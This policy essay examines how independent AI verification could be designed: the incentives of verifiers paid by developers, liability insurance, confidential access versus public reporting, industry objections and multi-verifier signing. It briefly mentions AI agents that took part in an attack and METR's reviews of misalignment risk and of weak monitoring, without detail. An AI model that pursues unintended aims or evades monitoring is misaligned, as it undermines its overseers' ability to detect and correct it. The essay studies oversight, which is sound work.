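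Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that one party should build the system, another should test it, and a third should set the standard. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, on a workshop held in February 2026, adds that competition among verifiers should improve the tests. Typical evaluations try a handful of prompts, but some failures appear only after hundreds of turns of conversation, so a verifier that could find those failures would have a better service to sell. A commentary in Fortune (2026) predicts that the federal FRONTIER Act will create a market of this kind and a new profession.

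Fathom acknowledges that that market doesn't exist at scale yet. Developers' demand for verification is weak, and investors are reluctant to fund firms that can't show they will grow.

The crux is what verifiers would compete on. A hospital wants a strict one. A developer choosing its own verifier wants a respected name, a low price and a pass. Suppose leniency would bring a verifier extra fees of F a year, its licence is worth V, and the government has a chance q of catching it and revoking the licence. Leniency pays when

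F > qV

If leniency earns a verifier $5 million in extra fees and being caught would lose it a licence worth $30 million, leniency is profitable as long as the chance of being caught is below one in six. Competition therefore makes verifiers strict only if someone other than the developer can tell a good verifier from a bad one.

The government could test how well a verifier checks claims about a running system by setting up a service that runs the wrong weights or has its filter switched off, and seeing whether the verifier notices. A verifier that secretly skipped half its checks would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten such trials. Assessments of dangerous abilities are much harder to test this way, because nobody has a reliable supply of models whose true risk is already known.

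### When the inspected party pays

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay that the Institute for Law and AI republished, argues that developers would choose lenient verifiers. Developers would typically select and pay the bodies that certify them, so a verifier with high standards could lose business. (The essay treats California's SB 813 as dead. The state has since enacted it, though without the shield from lawsuits that the essay criticises.)

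Credit ratings are a warning for AI verification, because the companies that create securities pay the agencies that rate them. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) examined 916 collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which pay investors from a pool of loans and bonds. It found that a leading agency had often given its top rating, AAA, to a larger part of a CDO than its own main model supported. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's standard for AA, the next grade down. The CDOs with the largest upward adjustments from the model's result were later downgraded the most.

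These figures don't prove that the fees caused the leniency, because there was no comparison group of ratings paid for by someone else. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that did have a comparison group. It covered 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air. Independent measurements put the true share at 59%.

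The researchers changed the rules for about half the plants, chosen at random. They assigned auditors to these plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

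The experiment changed several rules at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment. AI companies also face far more public scrutiny than a dye works in Gujarat. The result is still strong evidence against letting developers pick their verifiers. It doesn't count against private verifiers in general, since the honest reports came from the same industry as the false ones. A licensing system could copy the new rules by having the government assign verifiers from a list and pay them from a levy on developers. Tech Policy Press published a plan to pay independent AI assessors from a pooled fund, because many of them are small and could easily become dependent on the companies they evaluate.

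### Making insurers carry the risk

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. A developer would still choose its insurer and pay the premium, but a lenient insurer would have to pay the claims from its own capital. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) compares this with fire insurance. Part of the benefit of fireproofing a house goes to the neighbours, so the owner has too little reason to pay for it. An insurer that covers most of the street pays fewer claims when fires don't spread, so it has more reason than any one owner to insist on fireproofing.

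The policy limit caps this incentive. If the limit is $50 million and a check reduces the yearly chance of a loss that large by one percentage point, the check is worth $500,000 a year to the insurer. If the accident would cost society $5 billion, the same check is worth $50 million a year to the public. The insurer would refuse to pay $2 million a year for it, although the public should want it. A higher legal minimum for coverage would help, but only if insurers were willing to sell such policies.

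Insurers would also have to know what they were insuring. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that they can't see which models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist. Cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature, and insurers still never built the means to verify customers' security. A signed live status would give insurers much of the information they lack. So compulsory insurance seems more likely to give somebody a reason to buy verification than to replace it.

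The CDO market shows that having money at stake doesn't guarantee good judgement. AIG, one of the world's largest insurance groups, had promised, through a subsidiary, to cover losses on CDOs with top ratings. It lost so much that the US government had to rescue it in September 2008. Insurers compete too, and one that underestimates a risk wins customers immediately but pays for the mistake years later.

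The incentive is even weaker for model substitution. If the provider quietly switches the hospital to a cheaper model, a few patients may get worse summaries. If no one traces the harm to the switch, no one sues and the insurer pays nothing. Insurance works much better for large, visible accidents.

Verifiers can also be held liable. The hospital's contract could make Laboratory Y pay for losses caused by negligently reporting a status as "confirmed". A small laboratory couldn't cover a large claim from its own funds, so it would need professional insurance, which would give the insurer a reason to check the laboratory's work.

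### An inquiry that ran on the company's credits

METR's recent work shows how payment and access affect a verifier that is trying to be independent. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigate what its agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms:

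- The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and read about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.
- METR took no payment, but it accepted free API credits and used about $400,000 worth.
- OpenAI set the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July. Earlier incidents, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure and the company's plans for preventing a repeat were all out of scope.
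- OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the general terms of the inquiry. METR's private report quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI allowed 30 such quotations in the public one.

The transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR says are often unreliable. Stan (2026) points out in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the investigators used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Such a model might share the attackers' blind spots, or treat their reasoning as more normal than it was. Using a rival company's model would have reduced that worry, but OpenAI would probably have objected to sending its transcripts to a competitor.

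METR couldn't keep the credits as income, so they were a less serious pressure than the need to be invited back. METR writes that it knew its report might discourage companies from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its substantive conclusions. OpenAI also invited the investigators back twice, once to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they had complained of gaps, which a company trying to hide something would be unlikely to do. But an accident investigator with a legal right of entry wouldn't have had to consider how companies would react.

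### More access, less for the public to see

In October, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers didn't intend. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

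Anthropic had published a shortened version of that report. The reviewers saw examples that the public version left out, and these led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is probably the best argument for giving verifiers confidential access, since the public version alone would have given too favourable an impression. But the public cannot see those examples, so it has to trust the reviewers' judgement.

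Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access like an employee's. It wants evaluators to have relevant expertise and to hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

METR published two reports based on this closer access in November. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence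 it could and couldn't discuss.

The October reviewers saw little and published everything they wrote. In November, METR saw far more but had to leave out most of the best evidence. Outsiders could follow the October reasoning more easily, though the November judgement is probably better supported. The table of redactions is a sensible compromise because it at least shows readers where they are relying on trust.

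Access can also make a verifier too friendly with the company it audits. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo wants auditors to be able to question staff, because he says a million documents are as useless to them as none. But he also expects auditors with a desk and a badge to make friends and lose the will to criticise. The law professor Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company may not redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. Edwards still expects commercial and political motives to influence what Anthropic removes.

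Regular rotation of the embedded staff would reduce the friendship problem, but people would leave just as they had learned how things work there. It would also need more experts than the field seems to have. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* from DSIT, the UK's technology ministry, lists skills and access to information among the market's main problems.

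Even skilled people may lack sound methods. Cotra, who works at METR and took part in the Hugging Face inquiry, wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) in a personal capacity. Cotra worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that somebody could cleanly confirm or refute. Status claims about weights and filters are much closer to claims of that kind.

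### Objections from BSA, CDT and Schellman

The Business Software Alliance opposed SB 813 in a letter of 25 August, five days before the final vote (BSA, 2026). Its members include OpenAI, Microsoft and the auditing firm EY, so it represents companies that might be audited and one that might sell audits.

BSA calls a state scheme for IVOs premature because California hasn't decided which uses of AI need an audit or what an audit should cover. Cotra's description of the science supports this objection for assessments of dangerous behaviour. The objection is much weaker for identity, since a correct signature check gives the same result whoever runs it. California's agency could designate verifiers for identity and integrity claims first, and add other kinds of assessment as the methods improve.

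In its letter, BSA also criticises the weak entry requirements, which don't make applicants show minimum experience, recognised accreditation or independently validated methods. This is BSA's best point, although the agency can still add such requirements to its criteria. A long track record would be a poor test in such a new field, because it would favour large established firms regardless of their skill with AI. Asking applicants to find planted faults would measure their competence more directly.

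BSA would prefer international standards to Californian ones, and notes that one international committee has already published more than 20 on AI. BSA is clearly right in the case of a live status, because a hospital's gateway can't support a different signature format for every state. BSA also fears that voluntary audits will become compulsory in practice if courts can consider them, and it asked for a clause saying that the lack of an audit can't by itself prove negligence. Under SB 813, an audit is relevant but not conclusive. That covers how a court should treat an existing audit, but companies still don't know what effect not having one would have.

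BSA instead recommends risk management programmes and impact assessments. Companies carry these out themselves, so neither helps a customer who doubts the company's word.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, has nearly the opposite fear. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, it warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems too narrow to have changed what employers do. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because the law lets employers judge whether it covers their own tools.

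A status scheme could fail in the same way if each provider decided whether its service needed a status. A customer could then conclude nothing from a missing status. To prevent this, the scheme should define the services it covers in terms that an outsider can check, such as any model that a public hospital uses for patients' records.

Under the White House accord, six AI companies promised to hire outside auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps to design a developer's safety controls and later issues a favourable report on them. She wants assessors to disclose their business relationships before they start, use defined criteria and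 have their work independently reviewed.

Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from a rule that favoured accredited firms, which is a reason to be careful about accreditation in particular. The disclosure rule would burden Schellman as much as its competitors, and customers can already apply it by asking who else pays the verifier. Desai also warns that expensive assessments could exclude smaller developers, which is an argument for starting with cheap automated checks.

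### Who should hold the keys

A live status depends on the chip maker's key, the list of approved reference values, and the key that signs the result. Whoever controls the list decides what counts as the right model, and anyone with the signing key can declare any system verified.

Dividing these powers is safer. The examiners who tested version 2 sign a statement that they tested weights 41c9, and that signature puts the hash on the public list. Laboratory Y compares the running system with the list and signs the live result, but can't add to the list. The hospital's gateway requires both signatures. A corrupt laboratory employee could still sign a false result, but couldn't get new weights approved.

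When a single signature is enough to establish trust, one break-in at the signer can defeat the whole check, as happened in web security. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer of web certificates, and created false certificates for Google and other sites. Browsers accepted them because the signatures were genuine. The makers of the main browsers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted issuers, and the company soon went bankrupt.

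Several verifiers could share the power to sign. Suppose each of n verifiers has a probability p of wrongly approving a bad system, independently of the others, and the gateway demands k signatures. The chance of a false approval is

P = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from k to n

The table assumes that each verifier wrongly approves a bad system 1% of the time and fails to answer about a good one 1% of the time.

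| Signatures required | Bad system gets a status | Good system gets none |
|---|---|---|
| The only verifier's | 1% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 2.97% | 0.0001% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 2.97% |

Requiring two out of three verifiers to agree is better in both columns than using a single verifier. Letting the provider choose one verifier out of three makes false approvals almost three times as likely, even if everyone is honest.

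The two-out-of-three rule works this well only if the verifiers' mistakes are independent. If all three trust the same chip and there is a 0.5% chance that a flaw in it misleads them all, false approvals rise from 0.03% to about 0.53%. The verifiers should therefore use different evidence, with one relying on attestations, another on replay and the third on tests from outside. They should also have different sources of income, because three laboratories that depend on one developer could all give in to the same pressure.

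Withdrawal needs a different rule. If suspending a status takes two signatures, two compromised verifiers can stop an honest third from suspending it, but if it takes only one, a single mistaken or hostile verifier can shut down the hospital's service. A reasonable compromise would let any verifier attach a public warning at once, but require a second to agree before the gateway stopped sending notes.

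Open verification removes the verifier's special role. The provider publishes its hardware reports, source code and approved hashes, and answers a fresh challenge from anyone. A university, a rival company or a suspicious customer can then repeat the official check.

| Arrangement | What it guards against | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| One authority | A provider shopping for a lenient verifier; confusion over conflicting results | Somebody bribes it, breaks into it or puts political pressure on it |
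| Several verifiers that must agree | One verifier's mistake, corruption or stolen key | They share a flaw or a paymaster, or can't agree when a decision is urgent |
| Open verification by anyone | Collusion between official verifiers; a false result shown to one customer only | Nobody bothers to check, or the evidence is too secret to publish |

Open verification needs the least trust, but it works only for evidence that a provider can publish. A provider can publish a closed model's hash, attestations and server code while keeping the weights secret. The questions in a private safety test and the confidential examples behind METR's October judgement can't be made public.

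For the hospital, that suggests a different arrangement for each claim. Anybody should be able to check that weights 41c9 are running. Two of three separately funded verifiers could confirm that the filter is on, since that check may involve private traffic. A named body that the provider didn't choose should judge whether version 2 is good enough for routine notes, and it should have enough insurance to pay if it was careless.
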